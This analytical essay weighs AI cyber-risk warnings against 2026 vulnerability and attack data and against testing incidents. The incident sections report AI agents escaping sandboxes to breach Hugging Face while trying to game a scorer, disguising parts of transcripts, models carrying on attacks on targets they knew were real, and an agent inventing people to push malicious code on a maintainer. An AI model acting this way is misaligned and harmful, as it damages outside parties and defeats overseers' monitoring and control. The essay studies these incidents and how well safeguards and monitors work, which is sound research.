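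To estimate the untreated risk, an investigator would need an open-weight model of similar capability. Even if one appeared in early August, at the start of the estimated window, people would have had it for only about four months by early December.

### A surge in flaws and a smaller rise in attacks

The number of known software flaws rose sharply after April. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* cites Epoch AI's finding that 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. That month, a forum of security teams predicted about 66,000 newly listed flaws of all kinds for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The year's total had passed 100,000 by November. Nearly 17,500 were added to the US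 national database in October, about four times as many as a year earlier, according to Yahoo Finance calculations reported by IBTimes.

Dontje (2026) points out in *There's only so much code* that Microsoft's October release listed 1,415 flaws, compared with about 100 a month before June. On 2 November, Schneier (2026), a well-known security expert, endorsed a comment in *AI Vulnerability Finding* that in the previous month people had found 3% of all the critical flaws in recorded history.

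The surge supports the claim that AI models have become very good at finding flaws, but it doesn't measure Mythos's contribution. Help Net Security notes that some organisations had added old records to their lists, which inflates the totals. VulnCheck, a company that tracks flaws, credited AI with only 1,061 discoveries in the first half of the year, though NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) warns that such counts vary widely. Developers often wait until they have a fix before publishing a flaw, so some of October's flaws may have been found months earlier. The surge is therefore not evidence that models released that autumn caused it.

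Finding a flaw also differs from using it in an attack. The table compares published flaws with several measures of attacks. The first two figures come from Cisco Talos, the security research unit of a Glasswing partner, as reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). Google's figures come from *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026), and Kaspersky's from *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза* (CNews, 2026). An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to attack a system.

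| Measure | Periods | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Published flaws (Talos) | 2026 and a year earlier | up 105% |
| Flaws added to the US government's list of those used in attacks (Talos) | 2026 and a year earlier | up 37% |
| Flaws used in attacks, per month (Google) | 2025 and January–August 2026 | 10.5 to 18, up 71% |
| Flaws used before a fix existed, per month (Google) | 2025 and January–August 2026 | 8 to 11, up 38% |
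| Windows users who encountered exploits (Kaspersky) | second and third quarters of 2026 | up 21% |
| Linux users who encountered exploits (Kaspersky) | second and third quarters of 2026 | up 37% |

Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reported that the US list had shown no rise as of July. A threat researcher at Trend Micro said the numbers did not support the "doom and gloom prophets". By October the list was growing faster than the year before. This may be a real change, or evidence of earlier attacks may have taken months to arrive.

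VulnCheck uses a broader list and finds a larger increase. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that attackers use about 1.4% of published flaws and that this share has stayed stable. If the share is stable while the number of published flaws more than doubles, the number used in attacks more than doubles too. VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its list of those used in attacks during 2026, nearly five times the 283 that NDTV reports for the government's list, so the count depends heavily on what each organisation accepts as proof.

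The number of flaws that attackers use before a fix exists is the measure closest to Anthropic's worry, because attackers cannot have learned of these flaws from a published fix. Google's averages imply about 96 such flaws in 2025 and 88 in the first eight months of 2026. If each was an independent event, the 95% interval for the increase in the monthly rate runs from about 3% to 84%. Some increase is likely, but it could be very small. Google's 2026 average includes three months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it cannot show how much of any increase came afterwards.

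*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers had used about 1% of the flaws that AI discovered. This figure has the same problem as a self-negating score, because a flaw that defenders find and fix first is likely to go unused, however dangerous it was. In one Chrome update in July, Google fixed 433 flaws, 401 of which it had reported itself. The 1% figure also leaves out any flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

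### Repairs that reached other people

The benefits of Glasswing's repairs reached far beyond its partners, because when Microsoft or Google fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is protected. A later model of comparable capability is therefore less dangerous than Mythos would have been in April. If little harm follows that model's release, using it as evidence of how dangerous Mythos was would underestimate the original risk.

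However, the protection is far from complete. Maintainers had fixed only 97 of 1,094 serious flaws that Glasswing had confirmed in open-source software, according to figures in Verdict. Many users also don't install fixes. NDTV reports that in September about 41% of web traffic from Windows desktops in India came from Windows 10, whose users now get security fixes only if they are enrolled in an extended update programme.

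Spillover can also increase the risk for people who don't update. Attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs, and Hinton reports Talos's warning that AI now lets them do this faster. The repairs might therefore explain part of any rise in attacks on old devices. An investigator would have to separate attacks on flaws that Glasswing had made public from attacks on unpublished flaws.

This may allow a comparison of repaired and unrepaired systems within the natural experiment. If Anthropic was right, a comparable unrestricted model should do more damage to the unrepaired systems than to the repaired ones, including through flaws that were still secret. The two groups would need to be otherwise similar, which is unlikely, because an organisation that updates promptly probably also has better backups and more security staff.

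Hurried repairs can also cause harm. IBTimes reported that the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, another Glasswing partner, partly blamed outages at several large companies on unintended effects of patching. A count of every serious computer failure after April would include some caused by the safeguard rather than by attackers.

### Whether anyone would see the misuse

The measures in the table would miss many kinds of harm. The government's list counts distinct flaws, so a flaw adds one entry whether attackers use it against one hospital or a thousand. Kaspersky's figures count people who encountered exploits, which is closer to the number of attacks, but they don't show whether the attacks succeeded or whether AI helped.

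Misuse is even harder to detect when a model's weights are open. OpenAI can search its own records for accounts that misuse Astra, but nobody can do this for a model running on a criminal's computer. An unrestricted open-weight release would therefore best show the risk without safeguards, yet leave the fewest traces of misuse. Investigators would have to rely on what attackers left on victims' systems or what police found on computers seized from the attackers.

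In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht explains why the evidence may come late. He argues that an attack that used AI may look like the work of an unusually capable group, and that people will ask how the attackers did it only after dealing with the damage. He gives this as one of several reasons not to rely on a shocking event to bring about the AI policies people want.

Another of his reasons is that successful prevention may remove the smaller shocks. Once a model can help with serious harm, safeguards may keep careless or poorly resourced people from getting that help, but not a determined group that finds a loophole or steals the model. There might then be few small incidents before a large one, and no moderate event to prompt governments to act. Without such events, it would also be hard to judge how strict the rules should be.

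If Leicht is right, a lack of small incidents is weak evidence about the chance of a large one. An investigator who saw no minor AI-assisted break-ins might conclude that attackers had no use for the model, when in fact the safeguards had kept out only the less capable attackers.

The response to Mythos is partial evidence against the policy side of Leicht's argument. According to Reuters, officials in several countries met banks to assess the risk, and by early May the White House was considering rules for releasing new models, although Mythos had caused no known disaster. A demonstration of capability was enough to get governments' attention, at least for a while. But some security professionals thought this response went too far, and Leicht's argument would explain why such a disagreement is hard to settle.

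Leicht also notes that the situation could change if open models catch up. Small-time offenders could then get the same help as a determined group, so minor incidents should become more common. A rise in attacks by people with little skill would be an early sign that the restrictions had been preventing some attacks.

### What would count for or against the warning

The time since a comparable release also matters. Suppose there are normally ten major break-ins a year of the kind Anthropic feared, and that an unrestricted model as capable as Mythos would double the number if the warning is right and leave it unchanged if it is wrong. Three break-ins in the first three months would shift the odds against the warning by a factor of only about 1.5. Ten in the first year would shift them against it by a factor of about 22, while 20 would shift them in its favour by a factor of about 48. If investigators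 detected only half of the break-ins and counted five in the year, the factor against the warning would fall from 22 to less than 5. The calculation assumes that attacks occur independently and that nothing else changes the rate, so real evidence would be weaker.

Later harm would support Anthropic's original warning if it followed the arrival of a model that matched Mythos in tests but had weaker safeguards or none. Attacks would have to rise above their previous trend, and investigators would need to trace a good share of them to such models. The case would be stronger if the attackers had little skill or used unpublished flaws, and stronger still if systems without Glasswing's repairs suffered more than similar systems that had them. A single large attack would be much weaker evidence, since skilled criminals could have carried it out without AI.

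Evidence against the warning would have to come from a model of similar capability. If many people had downloaded an open-weight model of this kind, criminals were known to have tried it, and many systems remained unrepaired, then a year with no rise in serious attacks would be strong evidence against the forecast of severe harm. It would be evidence against the capability claim only if the model also failed to find new flaws in realistic conditions. If attacks stayed at their usual level because almost everyone had installed the repairs, the year would provide little evidence about what would have happened in April.

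The record up to December 2026 meets neither standard. Attackers were using more flaws by then, which fits the warning. But on most measures that increase was smaller than the increase in published flaws, and the published figures do not show that models like Mythos caused it. The comparison would be more convincing if Anthropic and its critics agreed in advance which open-weight model counts as a match, which attacks to count and how long to wait.

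## Incidents and near misses as evidence

Safeguards sometimes fail, and developers sometimes switch them off for a test that turns out to be less contained than they thought. The model's behavior then better reflects the risk without safeguards. In 2026 this happened in tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, each time on the real internet.

An incident alone doesn't show how large the risk is. Suppose a filter fails 200 times and serious harm follows four times. The untreated risk in those cases is 2%, but calculating it requires counting all 200 failures, including the 196 that didn't lead to serious harm. Many of those 196 will be near misses, in which some barriers to serious harm failed and others held.

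### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, using sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have had no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents escaped through a shared server that supplied them with software, then broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some.

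Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this.

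OpenAI had rated Sol below Critical, and its account gives no rating for the internal model. The breach suggests that the models may have deserved a higher rating, because a new kind of attack on a hardened target can qualify a model as Critical, and OpenAI's technical report describes the attacked systems as hardened. But Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. A score could therefore be accurate for one agent and still be a poor guide to what 700 can do.

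Most of the usual barriers were absent. OpenAI had switched off its filters for cyber misuse and did not use the standing instructions or the automatic reviewer that restrain the models in its products. Its monitoring of the models' written reasoning did not cover these tests. People also missed chances to intervene. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier test in which agents were already using a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI repaired the server after an outage in early July and resumed testing on 7 July.

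Other barriers held. Hugging Face's systems blocked some of the agents' requests, and the company disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. A few agents declined to take part on ethical grounds.

OpenAI later tried to estimate what the missing safeguards would have done. Adding the instructions and software from its products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These comparisons are valuable because they show how models behave with and without safeguards. But OpenAI describes some of the experiments as preliminary, and it already knew what had gone wrong when it ran them, whereas the next failure may look different.

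### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open.

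Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its targets were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected the same, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

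Anthropic's disclosure gives no danger rating for any of the three. The company's best-known warning, from April, was that the earlier Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws better than almost any human. These break-ins are poor evidence for that claim, because the models relied on basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage, although it was the oldest model. Six runs are too few to establish a pattern, but they illustrate that harm depends on a model's behavior and its targets' defenses as well as its capability.

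Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring that protect its public models but left the models' safety training in place. The test's isolation failed, and neither company checked the logs closely enough to notice. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed either, but the public software registry's own security system removed the malicious package after about an hour. Anthropic believes its usual safeguards would have blocked all of this behaviour. That is plausible, but the claim comes from the company that sells the protected models.

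### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst of these, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it.

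Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and Sol for the other two, both in a single run. At least one of these actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one of the 35 with Sol (3%), and none of the 44 with the other five models. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort. If the runs had been independent, a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol would have arisen by chance only about 2% of the time. Because they were not, the evidence that Mythos 5 behaves worse than Sol is much weaker than the percentages suggest.

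AISI does not compare its results with any earlier rating of the seven models. A capability rating would in any case have predicted only that Mythos 5 could write malicious code, not that it would deceive a stranger to get the code accepted. The test's design also contributed to the misbehavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond its task, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

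The developers' filters were off, and AISI had built no system to monitor the tests live. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a secure environment. AISI's general security monitoring then raised an alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff shut down the runs within an hour. AISI found no harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

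### Misuse by people

When people misuse a public model, its safeguards are usually on, so these cases are evidence of the risk that remains with protection, *p*(1 − *e*), rather than of the untreated risk. In November, Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's announcement that it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mainly by AI. The model's refusals had not kept the attackers out, but the company noticed suspicious activity through its monitoring in mid-September and traced it to a sophisticated espionage campaign.

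Anthropic's best-known rating at the time was the precautionary one for Claude Opus 4, which concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A spying campaign is not evidence for or against that rating. The campaign showed that a well-organised group wanted to use Claude for an attack and could partly succeed, which is relevant to any later forecast of cyber harm.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. The biological cases are closer to the risk that the Opus 4 rating addressed, and they give some idea of how many people attempt such misuse. But a disrupted attempt doesn't show whether the person would have succeeded with more help, and the report can only include people Anthropic caught.

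### Precursor analysis

Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has estimated the chance of rare reactor accidents partly by studying precursors, events that could have damaged a reactor core if more had gone wrong. For each event, analysts calculate the probability that the remaining barriers would also have failed, given the equipment that did fail. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

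In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The lining held and nobody was hurt. NRC analysts could still put the added chance of core damage at about six in a thousand, by estimating how likely the lining was to burst and how likely the emergency cooling was to fail afterwards.

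The same arithmetic would work for an AI model if someone could supply the numbers. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year to misuse a model, and three barriers stand in their way:

- A filter fails 5% of the time, so 50 attempts get past it.
- Account monitoring fails 10% of the time, so five of those 50 continue.
- The target's own defences fail 20% of the time, so one attempt succeeds.

If the failures are independent, the developer should expect one full failure a year, though there is about a 37% chance that a given year passes without one. An observer who counted only full failures would learn little from such a year, but an observer who counted the 50 attempts that got past the filter and the five that also got past the monitoring could estimate the danger fairly well.

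Barriers are much less safe when they share a weakness. Suppose that 1% of the attempts, or ten a year, use a method that defeats all three barriers, while each barrier's overall failure rate stays the same. Full failures then rise from one a year to about 11. In the extreme case, every attempt that gets past the filter also gets past the other barriers, and there are 50 full failures a year.

OpenAI's tests had a shared weakness of this kind. The decision to test the models without product safeguards removed the filters, the instructions and the automatic reviewer together, so none could back up the others. OpenAI's technical report therefore recommends several overlapping, independent controls. The agents' attempts were not independent either, because an agent that found a way through could share it with hundreds of others.

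The NRC's method also depends on records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail, collected over decades at many plants. AI developers have few comparable records for their filters. Filters also face deliberate attacks rather than mechanical wear, so a failure rate measured in September may be wrong by October if somebody has published a new way past the filter.

### The atmosphere without the ozone treaty

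Scientists can sometimes calculate what would have happened without a safeguard, instead of waiting for it to fail. In 1974 chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Countries signed a treaty in 1987 to restrict the gases, and the worst of the predicted loss never happened. In 2009 Paul Newman, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, and his colleagues simulated a world without the treaty, in which about two-thirds of the ozone present in 1980 was gone by 2065.

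People have good reason to believe this result even though nobody will observe it. Chemists had measured in laboratories how fast chlorine destroys ozone, and researchers had measured the same chemistry from aircraft over Antarctica. None of these measurements depended on whether the treaty worked. Researchers could also run their models with actual emissions and compare the results with the real atmosphere.

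The simulation still had to assume that people would have kept increasing production of the gases by about 3% a year. A similar calculation for AI would depend far more on assumptions about people. Contained tests can measure a model's capabilities, which roughly correspond to the chemistry. But the number of attackers, their persistence and their targets' responses depend on human behaviour, and nobody has measured them independently of the safeguards. A simulation of a year of unrestricted access to Astra would therefore mostly reflect the values assumed for these factors.

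### Incidents follow testing

All the agent incidents of 2026 described here began in cybersecurity tests. Developers test their most capable models the most, on the hardest tasks and with the safeguards off, so higher-rated models would have more incidents even if the score had nothing to do with risk. Suppose two models each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing an incident per run. If the developer gives the higher-rated model 100,000 runs and the other one 10,000, it should expect five incidents from the first and probably none from the second. A score that triggers more testing can produce the incidents that seem to confirm it, which is the reverse of a self-negating score.

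Test conditions also matter. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face breach. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. A capable model with solvable tasks and a modest reasoning budget might have caused no trouble. If a record of incidents leaves out these conditions, readers could mistake their effect for the effect of capability.

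The table shows how much the apparent rate of incidents depends on what one divides by.

| Tests | Incidents | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 runs | 43 runs with live internet | about 1 in 5 |
| AISI, Sol | 1 run | 35 runs with live internet | 1 in 35 |
| OpenAI, two models in the attack | about 700 agents | tens of thousands of agents, across several models | a few per cent at most |
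| Anthropic, first review | 6 runs | 141,006 runs that could have reached the internet | about 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, wider review | 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts | about 1 in 120 million |

Anthropic's two rates differ by a factor of thousands, mainly because the wider review covered far more records. The first rate may also be far too low as a measure of how the models behave when they have an open connection, because Anthropic included every run that could have reached the internet, and most may never have done so. The most useful figure would be the number of runs on the misconfigured machines.

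### Which incidents become public

An incident can count as evidence only if someone notices it. Anthropic's earliest break-ins dated from April, but the company found them only in July, after OpenAI had announced its own. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first scan missed a fourth incident, which the company disclosed on 9 September after broadening the search to 481 million transcripts. Anthropic says the wider scan found no other case of similar or worse severity. That result also calls for some caution, given the earlier miss and because the scan relied on an automatic first stage to flag 9.2 million transcripts and then on Claude to review them.

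Organisations that look for incidents and find none have less reason to publish. METR (2026) published such a result in August, reporting that a first scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. If developers have run similar searches, found nothing and not published, the public record makes incidents look more common, relative to the amount of testing, than they are. Incidents are probably missing from the record, however, if developers have not searched at all.

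Developers have also controlled much of what outside investigators could see. OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Fortune (2026) gives a narrower period beginning on 7 July, the date when nearly all the transcripts the investigators read begin. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions. They also had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI agents, because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts.

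The records may contain errors. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both could be true if the transcripts and logs recorded different things, but an investigator with only the transcripts would first have to find the disguised parts.

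Anthropic's arrangements with METR have become less restrictive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it removed nothing. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that, under a newer agreement from October, six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can also publish on incidents without prior approval, with redactions limited to matters such as customer data.

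### Danger or proof that the barriers work

People can read the same near miss in opposite ways. When a maintainer refused the malicious code in AISI's test, one reader could conclude that ordinary caution works, and another that one tired volunteer could have let the code through. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, says it might be the last one we get. Anthropic drew "cautious optimism" from its own incidents, because its newest model stopped by itself and the company thinks better isolation would have prevented them.

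One way to choose between these readings is precursor analysis, which estimates how likely the remaining barriers were to fail, given what had already gone wrong. A near miss is mostly reassuring if three strong, independent barriers remained, but the harmless outcome was largely luck if the only barrier left was a reviewer who catches half of all malicious code. Nobody has published such an estimate for AISI's incident, and it would be hard to make because people seldom measure how often maintainers accept code from strangers with false identities.

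The incidents also differ from the harms that the scores were meant to predict, so they should shift an observer's odds much less than the hundredfold change in the earlier example. Suppose a model with a valid Critical rating would break out of a badly isolated test in 20% of cases, and a weaker model in 10%. A single breakout would then only double the odds that the rating is valid. The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence that agents can do real damage without anyone telling them to, but much weaker evidence about whether a particular model belonged above or below a threshold.

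### Data that would connect incidents with scores

To test whether incidents rise with scores, an investigator would need to know each model's score before any incident and whether that score was confirmed or precautionary. The data would also have to include models without incidents. Developers would have to publish how many runs or user sessions each model had, which safeguards were on in each, how often every barrier failed, and how much the search for incidents probably missed. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to establish several of these facts, including which safeguards were active and whether the agent would have gone further under other conditions.

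The investigator could then compare models under the same conditions. AISI came fairly close by giving seven models the same two simulated networks. A better version would replace the live internet with a convincing imitation, stop agents from leaving messages for later runs, and include models with a wide range of scores. It would need only about 73 runs per model to distinguish a 20% rate of unsanctioned actions from a 5% rate, by the formula used earlier for comparing two groups. AISI ran 43 with Mythos 5.

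Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because OpenAI and Anthropic are now training their models to behave better in these situations. If that works, unsanctioned actions could become rarer while capability scores continue to rise. The models' conduct would have improved, but this would not show that the scores were wrong, since someone who stole such a model could still use all its capabilities.
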